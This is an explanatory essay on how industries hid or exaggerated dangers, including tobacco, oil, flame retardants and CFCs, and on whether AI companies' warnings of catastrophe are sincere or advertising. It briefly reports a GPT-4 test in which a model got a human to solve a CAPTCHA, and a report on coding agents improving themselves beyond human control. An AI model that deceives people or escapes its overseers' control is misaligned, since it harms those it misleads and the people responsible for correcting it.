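# Industry interests behind inflated and deflated claims about AI risk

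## How industries have hidden dangers, and sometimes exaggerated them

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of their leaders have publicly warned that these systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. (Extinction or a comparably permanent disaster is often called an "existential risk".) Others in the industry, including investors and some prominent scientists, reply that the danger is negligible or speculative and that laws against it would do more harm than good. Each side accuses the other of self-interest. Critics of the warnings call them either a bid for rules that suit the biggest companies or advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Critics of the dismissals say that AI companies and their backers are doing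 what cigarette makers and oil companies did when scientists found that their products caused harm.

People often confuse three kinds of claim in this dispute. Capability hype is the claim that AI systems can do, or will soon do, more than the evidence supports. Risk alarm is the public claim that AI could cause catastrophe. Risk dismissal is the public claim that catastrophic risk from AI is negligible, unproven or not worth regulating. A claim is strategic if somebody makes it for its effect on other people, whether or not they believe it, and claims of all three kinds may or may not be strategic. Whether a claim is sincere is also a separate question from whether it is true, since a company can honestly believe something false, or say something true only because it benefits from saying it.

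Both accusations borrow from older industries, above all from tobacco, whose private files courts and leakers have opened to an unusual degree.

### How tobacco companies organised doubt

Between 1950 and 1952 researchers published population studies and animal experiments linking smoking to cancer, and newspapers and mass-market magazines reported the findings. In December 1953 Paul Hahn, the president of American Tobacco, sent telegrams to the heads of seven other tobacco companies and a growers' organisation, asking them to meet. Most of them gathered at the Plaza Hotel in New York on 14 December, with people from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. One large company, Liggett, stayed away because it thought the industry should ignore the controversy. The fullest account of these meetings is the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact* (2003).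 It is one party's case in a lawsuit, not a court's findings, but it quotes heavily from the companies' own papers.

Hill & Knowlton's planners wrote that their clients' only problem was confidence and how to establish it. On 24 December they proposed that the companies set up a joint committee to sponsor research on smoking and health, and announce it nationwide as news and in advertisements. The executives accepted the plan at a second Plaza meeting on 28 December. *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on appeal in the same lawsuit, describes evidence that the companies had also agreed not to compete on safety, so none would advertise that a filter or a longer butt made its brand less likely to cause "you-know-what".

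On 4 January 1954, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" ran as a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers. Fourteen companies and growers' and warehouse associations signed it. They acknowledged that doctors of professional standing had run the experiments linking smoking to lung cancer. But they argued that the disease had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed about which mattered, that there was no proof smoking was one of them, and that the statistics could apply equally to many other aspects of modern life. They said they believed their products were not injurious. They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to fund research under a scientist of unimpeachable integrity, with an advisory board of disinterested scientists.

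Some reputable scientists still doubted the link in early 1954. At trial half a century later, the companies argued that their pledges were not false when they made them and that they had kept them. But the industry held to the same "open question" position for more than forty years while evidence against it piled up, some of it from the industry's own laboratories.

The new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later became the Council for Tobacco Research. For its first year, each cigarette maker pledged a quarter of a cent for every thousand cigarettes it had made in 1953, plus another 50 percent. By the U.S. Department of Justice's count, the manufacturers in the lawsuit paid about $473 million into the organization's general fund between 1954 and 1999. The committee looked for a research director but met reluctance, so it decided to recruit an advisory board first, hoping that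 people would feel more comfortable in a group. It wrote to nine scientists, and the two who declined both had connections with the National Cancer Institute.

Much of the research that followed was respectable, but the committee spent most of its money on genetic and environmental theories of cancer and on basic processes of disease, and very little on whether smoke causes tumours. Two British scientists who visited in 1964 reported that it supported only fundamental research "of little relevance to present day problems". Executives were blunter in private. Timothy Hartnett, president of Brown & Williamson and soon to be the committee's chairman, wrote in December 1953 that cancer research could be only half an answer, that public relations was the other half, and that the industry would have to decide how to handle any seriously negative results. Helmut Wakeham, research director at Philip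 Morris, later conceded that the industry wanted evidence which it believed "denies the allegation that cigarette smoking causes cancer".

Meanwhile, the tobacco industry ran a large publicity campaign. In April 1954 Hill & Knowlton printed 205,000 copies of a booklet of sceptical scientific excerpts and sent it to 176,800 doctors. A newsletter, *Tobacco and Health*, reached a circulation of 520,000 by 1962, with more than half of the copies going to doctors, dentists and medical schools. According to Hill & Knowlton, the newsletter's main purpose was to show the medical profession research that often had nothing to do with tobacco and pointed to other causes of cancer, such as viruses and air pollution.

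Tobacco companies probably get too much credit for inventing these methods. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the sugar industry set up a research foundation in 1943, eleven years before the tobacco committee was formed, and that the committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. *The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that sugar companies devised many of the methods now attributed to tobacco.

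The tobacco industry's most famous sentence, "Doubt is our product", comes from a nine-page marketing paper written in 1969. Secondary accounts disagree about which company produced the paper. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, a wiki page that copies the archive's catalogue entry, places it in Brown & Williamson's files, under that company's document numbers. SourceWatch's educated guess at the writer is Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, because a neighbouring memo from the executive John Burgard ordered the project. The proposal was to print text about smoking and health inside cigarette advertisements, on the reasoning that doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and to establish a controversy. Brown & Williamson did develop such advertisements for its Kool brand and tested them on focus groups.

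On its own, the sentence is weaker evidence than the confession readers usually take it for. The writer also wanted to put across what the paper calls the real facts about smoking, and a companion sheet of objectives describes the cancer link as a false conviction spread by publicity-seekers, so someone who believed the company line could have written both. A July 1963 paper in the same company's files is more damaging. In it, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, assessed the US Surgeon General's coming report and, according to PBS's summary, thought it highly likely that cigarettes would turn out to cause cancer. That was six years before the company's marketing staff proposed to sell doubt about the link.

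In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade bodies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law against organised crime. The trial lasted nine months, with 84 live witnesses and almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against most of the companies in a 1,683-page opinion. *The RICO case turns 10 today* (2016), from the UCSF Industry Documents Library, reprints a passage in which she wrote that they had known many of the facts about smoking for at least fifty years and had denied them to the public, the government and the public health community. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the judgment in 2009. However, Kessler found that the government had not proved one serious accusation, that the companies deliberately chose not to use or market feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes, even though the Department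 of Justice had millions of pages to draw on.

### A checklist from five cases

*The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) tried to find out whether other industries worked in the same way as tobacco by comparing it with four other cases. The coal industry avoided compensating many miners for black lung disease. The sugar industry steered blame for heart and metabolic disease towards dietary fat. Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine, attacked a scientist who had found that atrazine disrupts hormones in aquatic animals. The Marshall Institute, a think tank of Cold War physicists, and some associated scientists played down the effect of fossil fuels on the climate. Goldberg and Vandenberg began with tobacco, reading company documents, scholarly books, journal articles and investigative journalism, and recorded every action that looked like an attempt to falsify information,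 undermine facts or mislead. They then went through the other four cases one at a time, adding new tactics and widening the definitions of old ones where a case differed slightly.

They identified 28 tactics and adopted a working definition of manufactured doubt as the "deliberate alteration and misrepresentation of knowable facts" and research findings to serve an agenda, often a financial one. This definition excludes honest errors and claims about questions that nobody can yet answer. A person who dismisses a danger that science has not settled may therefore be wrong or reckless without having manufactured doubt.

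Goldberg and Vandenberg number the tactics they identified but don't group them. The table below groups the tactics by what each one acts on and shows in how many of the five cases they found it.

| What the tactic acts on | Found in all five cases | Found in one to four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Attack the design of unwelcome studies; misrepresent data | Suppress incriminating information (4); publish misleading literature (4); blame other causes (4); dictate how to measure exposure or harm (4); host one-sided conferences (3); avoid or abuse peer review (3); abuse requests for data (2); question causation despite strong evidence (1) |
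| Authority and reputation | Recruit reputable people | Pose as a defender of health or truth (4); hide one's involvement (3); use credentials from an unrelated field (2); alter the product to seem healthier (1) |
| Public opinion | Use hyperbolic or absolutist language | Exploit scientific illiteracy (4); run a public relations strategy (3); court the mass media (3); treat the harm as normal (3); invoke liberty or overregulation (2); appeal to emotion (2); claim a slippery slope (2); argue against straw men (1, the climate case only) |
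| Government, critics and victims | Influence government and laws | Swamp regulators (2); attack opponents (2); exploit victims' lack of money or influence (2) |

Attacking study design means seizing on flaws that barely change a result, such as a slightly small sample. Misrepresenting data includes both picking out favourable figures and designing a study so that it will fail to find harm. The hyperbolic language often consists of calling one's own studies "sound science" and the other side's "junk science". The Marshall Institute used several tactics at once when it gave members of the US government a report that attributed rising temperatures to the sun. The report included the graphs that fitted this claim and left out the ones that did not, and cabinet members praised it.

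Those cabinet members illustrate a distinction that Goldberg and Vandenberg draw between manufacturers of doubt, who manipulate information, and perpetuators, who pass it on, knowingly or not. Perpetuators include journalists, bloggers, officials and ordinary people. A campaign can therefore be dishonest at its source even when most of the people repeating its message believe it.

Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that the five universal tactics are the most effective ones and the strongest sign that an organisation's doubts are not authentic. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because they chose cases that earlier writers had already documented as doubt campaigns and did not compare them with companies that were in the right or honest charities. Almost any organised interest recruits respected experts and lobbies the government, including one with a true case. How often an honest organisation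 would show all five tactics is unknown, so showing all five is weaker evidence of inauthentic doubt than it seems.

They concede a good part of this. They did not review the literature systematically, and no agreed criteria exist for what counts as a tactic. They sometimes had to infer intent from another writer's phrasing, and a missing tactic may just mean a missing document. They also acknowledge that health campaigners with strong evidence exaggerate and hold one-sided conferences without intending to mislead. For these reasons, they want anyone who uses the list to weigh the tactics as well as count them, with hidden evidence counting for much more than a conference. All five cases also involve an organisation that played down a danger. The list was never a test for people who exaggerate one, so it needs some adapting for claims about AI, where people are accused of both.

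### How outsiders proved it

Camargo (2026), in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, treats intent as the feature that separates denialism from error, and grants that outsiders can rarely see it directly. In his account, access to internal documents never meant for the public settled the question in certain cases.

*The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) recounts that somebody leaked a few thousand internal tobacco industry documents to a tobacco-control researcher in 1994, and that millions more came out in 1998 under a settlement between the industry and the attorneys general of 46 states. The archive at the UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million. The documents revealed the motives behind measures that had looked harmless or even public-spirited. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a planning document from 1989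 shows that companies knew their voluntary marketing codes did not work and promoted them anyway, to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments. Other files revealed that the real purpose of the industry's programmes to discourage youth smoking was to fight regulation.

Internal documents can also show what result a sponsor expected from a study before it began. In Nieman Reports, David Michaels, who was in charge of worker safety at the US Department of Energy from 1998 to 2001, describes a study of benzene, which causes leukaemia. After American and Chinese scientists had found blood disorders in workers whose exposure was within the legal limit, the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, raised more than $20 million for its own study. The institute stated in internal documents that it expected the study to show no significant risk from exposure within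 current limits. Michaels also describes how the beryllium industry hired a consulting firm to argue that the science of beryllium lung disease was too uncertain for a new workplace standard. The Department of Energy still cut its exposure limit to a tenth of the old one.

Most of the evidence on how the fossil fuel industry presented climate change comes from comparing what one company, ExxonMobil, told different audiences. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, 2017) covers 187 documents from 1977 to 2014: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed articles, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid columns in the New York Times written in the style of editorials. Supran and Oreskes coded each document for whether it accepted that climate change is real and human-caused or cast doubt on it. Of the peer-reviewed articles that took a position,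 83% accepted it, as did 80% of the internal papers. Only 12% of the advertorials accepted it, while 81% expressed doubt.

ExxonMobil objected that the study combined two companies that did not merge until 1999. Exxon's scientists had done most of the research, while Mobil had bought most of the early advertorials. This is a fair criticism of the original sample. Supran and Oreskes responded in 2020 with further documents and stood by their conclusion for Exxon, Mobil and the merged company.

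A second study, *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023), compared every temperature projection that the company's scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the test, between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. On average they implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, about the same as projections by academic and government scientists. On a scale where 100% is a perfect forecast, the company's projections averaged 72%, while those the NASA scientist James Hansen presented in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. An accurate forecast is not quite proof of knowledge, and Exxon's scientists attached error bars to their projections, as other scientists did. But they had rejected the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000. In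 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, was still telling the public that such projections came from unproven models or sheer speculation.

Misrepresentation can also be found without a leak, by checking claims against their cited sources. In *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues (2014) checked the claims of two companies that opposed plain cigarette packs in Britain, British American Tobacco and Japan Tobacco International. Japan Tobacco International had escaped the litigation that opened other companies' files. They found 28 instances of misleading quotation in 15 pages from British American Tobacco, and 13 in 26 pages from Japan Tobacco International. For example, Japan Tobacco International reported that a review of the evidence had found the overall pattern "mixed", but left out the rest of the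 sentence, in which the reviewers said that the pattern tended to support plain packs. British American Tobacco noted that no smoker in a survey had named packaging among the reasons for quitting, but the survey had not offered packaging as an answer.

The method is slow. An experienced researcher needed 26 working days to analyse 105 of the 1,521 pages that four companies had submitted. The method can establish that a text misleads, but not that anyone meant it to. Still, innocent haste seems a poor explanation for 28 errors in 15 pages, since every one of them distorted the source.

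The last line of evidence is statistical and concerns the funding effect, the tendency of sponsored research to reach conclusions that suit the sponsor. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) is the classic measurement of it. Barnes and Bero gathered 106 review articles, all covering much the same research, and tested which factors predicted their conclusions. Of the 31 reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Of the 75 others, 10 did. The odds of that conclusion were 29 to 2 for the industry-linked reviews and 10 to 65 for the rest, a ratio of about 94. After adjustment for article quality, peer review, topic and year, the odds ratio was 88.4, and industry affiliation was the only factor that still predicted the conclusion. The 95% confidence interval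 runs from 16.4, which is still a very large effect, to 476.5. It is so wide because only two industry-linked reviews did not conclude that passive smoking was harmless.

The pattern has continued in more recent tobacco research. Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* cites a 2017 review of a toxicology journal's tobacco papers. Of those with industry-affiliated authors, 76% drew conclusions that favoured the industry and none drew an unfavourable one. Tobacco is an extreme case, though, and a poor guide to the usual size of the effect. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) pooled comparisons of drug and device studies and found that company-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about 1.34 times as often as others, compared with a ratio of about 7 for the passive-smoking reviews.

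A funding effect might arise because a sponsor pays scientists to change their minds, or because it is good at finding scientists who already agree, and who may be sincere. The effect alone is not enough to tell which happened. It also does not make any one paper wrong, and Camargo notes that a conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify a result. But a funding effect does justify lower confidence in sponsored work as a whole, roughly in proportion to how large the effect has been in that field.

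### Industries that exaggerated danger

Some industries sell protection, and fear increases their sales. The evidence that they have exaggerated dangers is thinner and less well known than the evidence that tobacco companies hid them. This may have little to do with how common exaggeration is. People injured by a product can sue, and lawsuits force companies to hand over their files, but hardly anyone sues a company for frightening them too much.

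The best-documented case concerns flame retardants, chemicals that manufacturers add to furniture foam. In 2012 the Chicago Tribune series *Playing With Fire* investigated Citizens for Fire Safety, which had presented itself as a coalition of fire professionals, doctors, educators and community activists. Its only members were Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, the three largest makers of flame retardants. Its star witness, the burn surgeon David Heimbach, had told California lawmakers about a baby who died of burns after a candle set fire to a pillow that contained no retardant. The reporters found no record of such a patient, and the group had paid Heimbach. House fires do kill people, but the industry exaggerated how much the chemicals helped. Tests by government scientists had found that foam with the usual dose burned much as untreated foam did.

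In the same campaign, these companies talked up the danger of fire, which their chemicals were supposed to prevent, while playing down evidence that the chemicals were toxic. Smouldering cigarettes started many of the fires. Cigarette makers did not want to redesign their product to go out by itself, so they had worked for years to turn fire officials' attention to the furniture.

In medicine, this kind of exaggeration is called disease mongering. *Selling sickness* (Moynihan, Heath and Henry, 2002) describes it as stretching the boundaries of treatable illness to enlarge the market for treatments. Its examples include drug companies presenting baldness as a medical problem, shyness as a widespread psychiatric disorder, and the risk of a future fracture as a disease in itself. One method is to use the highest available estimate of how many people have a condition. Australian advertisements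 used a figure of 39% for the share of men visiting a family doctor who have erection problems. That figure included men who had problems only occasionally, and another Australian survey had put the rate among men in their forties at 3%. Such exaggeration is hard to identify clearly because most of the conditions are real and some patients suffer badly from them. Disputes are usually about where a company sets the boundary of an illness, and seldom about an outright false claim.

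Political scientists use the term threat inflation for claims about an enemy that go beyond what a disinterested analyst would accept. The standard example is the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when US Air Force analysts and their allies in Congress warned that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, was one of the most vocal. He drew partly on briefings from Thomas Lanphier, a vice president of Convair, which built America's Atlas intercontinental missile. By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought the official estimate of Soviet launchers down to between 10 and 25, and the true number was about four. Self-interest is hard to separate from honest error here, because Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was boasting about missiles that did not exist, the early estimates rested on very little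 information, and Air Force officers may well have believed the warnings.

For all of these sellers, more fear meant more demand for their chemicals, pills or missiles. By contrast, a company that stresses a danger caused by its own product puts off customers and gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue or regulate it. Such companies usually have an incentive to keep quiet or deny the danger, as the tobacco, coal, sugar and oil companies did. There are almost no documented cases of a firm overstating the harm from its own main product. A few firms have admitted such a harm or backed limits on it, but in unusual circumstances.

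Some cigarette makers had reasons to break with the rest of the industry. Liggett, which had skipped the Plaza Hotel meeting, did so in the 1990s. It admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and it helped the government's lawyers against the other companies. Judge Kessler found that it had thereby withdrawn from the conspiracy. Liggett was the smallest of the manufacturers and sold mostly discount cigarettes with little conventional advertising, and it had more to gain from settling lawsuits than from defending the industry's reputation. Philip Morris is a less flattering example. It supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the US Food and Drug Administration, while its main competitors opposed it. Those competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising would tend to keep Philip Morris's brand in the lead.

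The closest precedent is DuPont, which in the 1980s made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer. DuPont responded with newspaper advertisements promising to stop production if reputable evidence showed a hazard to health, then spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence fell short. In September 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica, it supported international limits. In early March 1988 its chairman still told US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported measurable ozone loss over populated latitudes, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely.

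James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's money in the air* (1997) that commercial strategy had a lot to do with DuPont's change of position on CFCs. CFCs were a cheap commodity with thin margins. The substitutes would cost several times as much, nobody would buy them unless the law required it, and DuPont was better placed than most of its rivals to develop them. The order of events also allows a more charitable explanation. Each of the company's moves followed new evidence, and it had cut back its own work on substitutes around 1981, which would be strange if it were planning to profit from a ban. Both explanations may be right. Either way, the danger was real and DuPont never overstated it. The company acknowledged it late and probably stood to gain from doing so.

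## The view that warnings of AI danger are advertising

Companies rarely overstate the harm from their own products, so it is odd that several AI executives say theirs could kill everyone. A popular explanation is that these warnings are advertising, because they make the products seem powerful. This idea began as a complaint about critics of technology companies and only later became a complaint about the companies themselves.

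Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology and turns them into warnings. The company promises that its invention will transform society for the better, and the critic agrees that it will transform society but predicts harm. Vinsel's examples include Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* and the Netflix film *The Social Dilemma*, which both portray social media companies as able to predict and steer what their users do. The companies tell advertisers much the same thing, so a viewer horrified by Facebook's power over people's minds has also accepted Facebook's argument for buying its ads. The journalist Joseph Bernstein made a similar point about the panic over political disinformation, which,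 as Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* quotes him, "supports Facebook's sales pitch".

Criticism counts as criti-hype only if the company's claim is inflated. If Facebook really could steer voters, Zuboff's warning would be correct. So anyone who describes a warning about AI as criti-hype has to show that the technology is weaker than its makers say.

Vinsel's essay describes companies that boast about their technology and outsiders who warn of its dangers. AI companies do both, so some writers have extended the term "criti-hype" to cover companies' warnings about their own technology. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism" that a company uses to promote the power of its technology.

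### From criti-hype to "doom trolling"

Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender applied this criticism to AI in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They argue that corporate papers, such as Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", exaggerate what language models can do, and that people who fear AI then cite those papers as evidence that machines might destroy humanity. On this account, the warnings rest on promotional claims, as in Vinsel's examples. Hanna and Bender also wrote that language models understand nothing and cannot reason, and compared them to enormous Magic 8 Balls. That part is now outdated, since the models of 2026 plainly can reason through hard problems. People can still exaggerate what a capable product does, but less of the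 alarm about a product is hype when the product can do more.

Bender made the same argument to the BBC in 2026 for the article "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her describing the companies' alarms as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". Critics are often thinking of times when a company held back a model as too dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

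Quanta Magazine (2026) gives a more specific example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4, a document describing the model's training, failures and safety problems. The card describes how the model got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Writers such as Yuval Noah Harari have retold the story to large audiences. But the card left out the prompts and interventions people had used to help the model, so the model seemed more independent than it was. Companies publish system cards voluntarily, and Quanta Magazine suggests that frightening stories in them may be "the best advertising money can't buy". Outsiders could check this exaggeration, but it does not establish why OpenAI told the story that way, because a hurried summary would leave out the same details.

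The computer scientist Cal Newport gave the practice its best-known name, "doom trolling", in a New York Times op-ed in June 2026. Anthropic had just published a report, "When AI builds itself", on the possibility of coding agents improving themselves beyond human control. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport asks readers to imagine Ford releasing a slick paper warning that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that nothing can be done while less cautious car companies exist. He argues that AI companies should stop building their products, and try to stop everyone else, if they think those products might destroy the economy or the species, and that otherwise they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

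Newport's argument overlooks that a company may sincerely warn of danger and still keep building. According to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that it is responsible for a cautious company to reach the most advanced systems first, with safeguards, because more reckless rivals would otherwise get there ahead of it. That belief is convenient for Anthropic, but a person could hold it honestly. The Ford comparison also weakens the charge of marketing. Ford would never publish such a paper because it would ruin truck sales, so if AI companies profit from doing the same, their buyers must respond to danger very differently from truck buyers.

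### How alarm could pay

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested in Undark in 2023 why they might. Hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. "Doomsaying is great marketing", Calo wrote. His argument, and that of most writers who agree with him, comes to this:

1. A machine that could end civilisation would have to be extremely capable, so warning about it tells people that the company's technology is, or soon will be, extremely capable.
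2. People who believe this are more likely to invest in the company, buy from it or work for it.
3. The company gains more from them than it loses by frightening everyone else.
4. Therefore warnings pay.

Only some dangers imply that a product is capable. A truck that catches fire is merely defective, but the machines in stories of AI causing extinction usually outwit people, which takes skill. It is less obvious that a business would want software that might escape its operator's control. Calo answers that business customers are more immediately afraid of being left behind by competitors who adopt AI, and that governments have the same fear about China. Brian Merchant, whom Techdirt also quotes, thinks AI companies need not worry about scaring off customers when they are selling "the fearsome power that your service promises".

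Critics usually assert that companies gain from frightening people, and seldom mention what companies might lose by it. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) give one of the fullest lists of these gains in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. They write that talk of existential risk improves a company's public relations by making its technology sound sophisticated, helps it recruit by making the work sound important, and encourages investment, for which they cite an editorial in *Nature*. They add that news organisations gain too, since drama attracts readers. Yet earlier in the paper, they list whether AI companies benefit from such talk among the questions on which people disagree.

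Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, defends a weaker version of this view, that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a viral post about the danger of superintelligence. Coxon had written that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was no marketing stunt. Serazio argues that an AI able to wipe out civilisation could surely handle some work emails, so a warning may help to sell shares in companies that hope to go public at a trillion dollars, even if the risk is real and the speaker means every word.

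This is the most defensible form of the argument. It doesn't assume a hidden motive, and it fits Calo's view that most people who signed the 2023 statement were genuinely concerned. But it gives no reason to disbelieve the warning, because on Serazio's account a true and sincere warning would promote AI just as well.

The argument still requires that alarm sells AI, and some of Serazio's own research fits this poorly. He studied more than seventy recent television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the adverts, AI organises book clubs and writes children's fan letters. If doom sold AI to ordinary consumers, at least some of the commercials should feature it. A defender of the argument could reply that the warnings are aimed at investors rather than at the consumers who see television commercials.

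### Does alarm sell?

Hardly anyone has tested whether warnings of AI danger work as advertising, and the closest studies measure other things. A good experiment would describe the same AI company to two groups of investors or customers, add a warning of catastrophe for one group, and compare how much each group was willing to pay.

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) covers 7,787 articles on AI risk that the Wall Street Journal published between January 2016 and December 2025, sorted by type of risk. The study tests whether shares that move with each type of news earn different average returns from other shares. The main test included privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. It left out the category closest to extinction risk, which covers failures and safety problems in AI systems themselves. The results reject the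 hypothesis that none of the four included types matters to returns, so investors do seem to take some AI risks into account. But a difference in returns is compensation for holding a risky share, so it does not show whether a company gains by issuing a warning.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested two warning labels on a chatbot that flattered its users. One label disclosed the flattery, and the other also described its effects. Compared with no label, they lowered users' moral trust in the system by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively, and their stated likelihood of returning by 0.15 and 0.11. These effects are small, as the researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, but they run against the idea that warnings attract customers. The study is only weak evidence about warnings of catastrophe, because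 flattery is a defect that doesn't suggest a system is powerful.

The remaining evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic, whose chief executive is among the most prominent people warning about AI, raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that tales of rogue AI agents impress potential investors. Axios similarly describes danger as a message that works for fundraising but scares consumers. It also quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who attributed the warnings partly to fundraising, with some self-justification and probably a little ego. This is all plausible, but investors had other reasons to want a share of a leading AI company, and the size of a funding round doesn't show how much of the money, if any, the warnings attracted.

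The evidence that alarm hurts the industry is more plentiful. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 US voters in March 2026, 26% viewed AI positively and, according to Fortune (2026), 46% viewed it negatively. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, compares the industry to a company selling a cursed microwave that paralyses its owners and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of doing something much worse. Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in April that some of the talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences.

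The public backlash against AI has causes other than warnings of extinction. In Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026), strategists at the bank Morgan Stanley name job losses and electricity bills as the two main concerns in the public outcry. The investment bank Jefferies thought opposition to data centres was "sapping confidence" among investors. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports that developers cancelled a record number of data centres in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. This matters to AI companies because they are short of computing power. Executives' predictions about jobs probably made the backlash worse, but it is unknown how much their predictions about extinction added to it.

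Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reports that lawmakers and staff in both parties want AI leaders to stop talking about catastrophe and digital sentience. John Curtis, a Republican senator from Utah, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" in trying to sell AI to the public. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". Some politicians suspect that the warnings are advertising. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Senator Ted Budd asks whether the companies are "generating their own demand for future security products".

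The senators' anger makes it harder to believe that warnings are good for business overall, but the warnings could still have been meant as advertising, since a campaign can fail. The best defense of the theory is that the harms and benefits fall on different companies. When Amodei says that AI is dangerous, people may become more afraid of everybody's AI but also more inclined to think that Anthropic is one of the few companies careful enough to build it. Anthropic could then gain while the industry as a whole lost, though nobody has measured that either.

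### Why most technology executives don't warn

In a December 2024 post for his newsletter, Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely reasoned that if warnings of extinction helped the technology industry, the heads of its largest companies should be among the most vocal in giving them. At the time, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and all nine had outperformed the S&P 500 share index in the two years since ChatGPT's release. Yet Lovely found that Elon Musk was the only current head of a big technology company who explicitly called AI an existential risk. The table draws on that post and on Lovely's longer collection of executives' statements.

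| Company | Main business | What its leaders said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips for training and running AI | Jensen Huang, 2023: AI is "no different than how microwaves work", and he has never worried about it |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Satya Nadella, 2023: runaway AI would be "a real problem", but he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving |
| Meta | Advertising on social media | Mark Zuckerberg, 2016: fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid. In 2024: the next year's systems would not come close to posing existential risks |
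| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | Jeff Bezos, 2018: the idea of an AI overlord is "overhyped". Andy Jassy, 2024: praised AI's benefits and did not mention extinction |
| Apple | Phones and computers | Tim Cook, 2023: asked about extinction, called for regulation but did not answer the question |
| Google | Advertising and search | Sundar Pichai, 2023: humanity might at some point lose control of the technology |

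These executives generally said that AI would do enormous good and that its risks were manageable, as one would expect from people with a product to sell. But Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Pichai's remark is clearly a warning.

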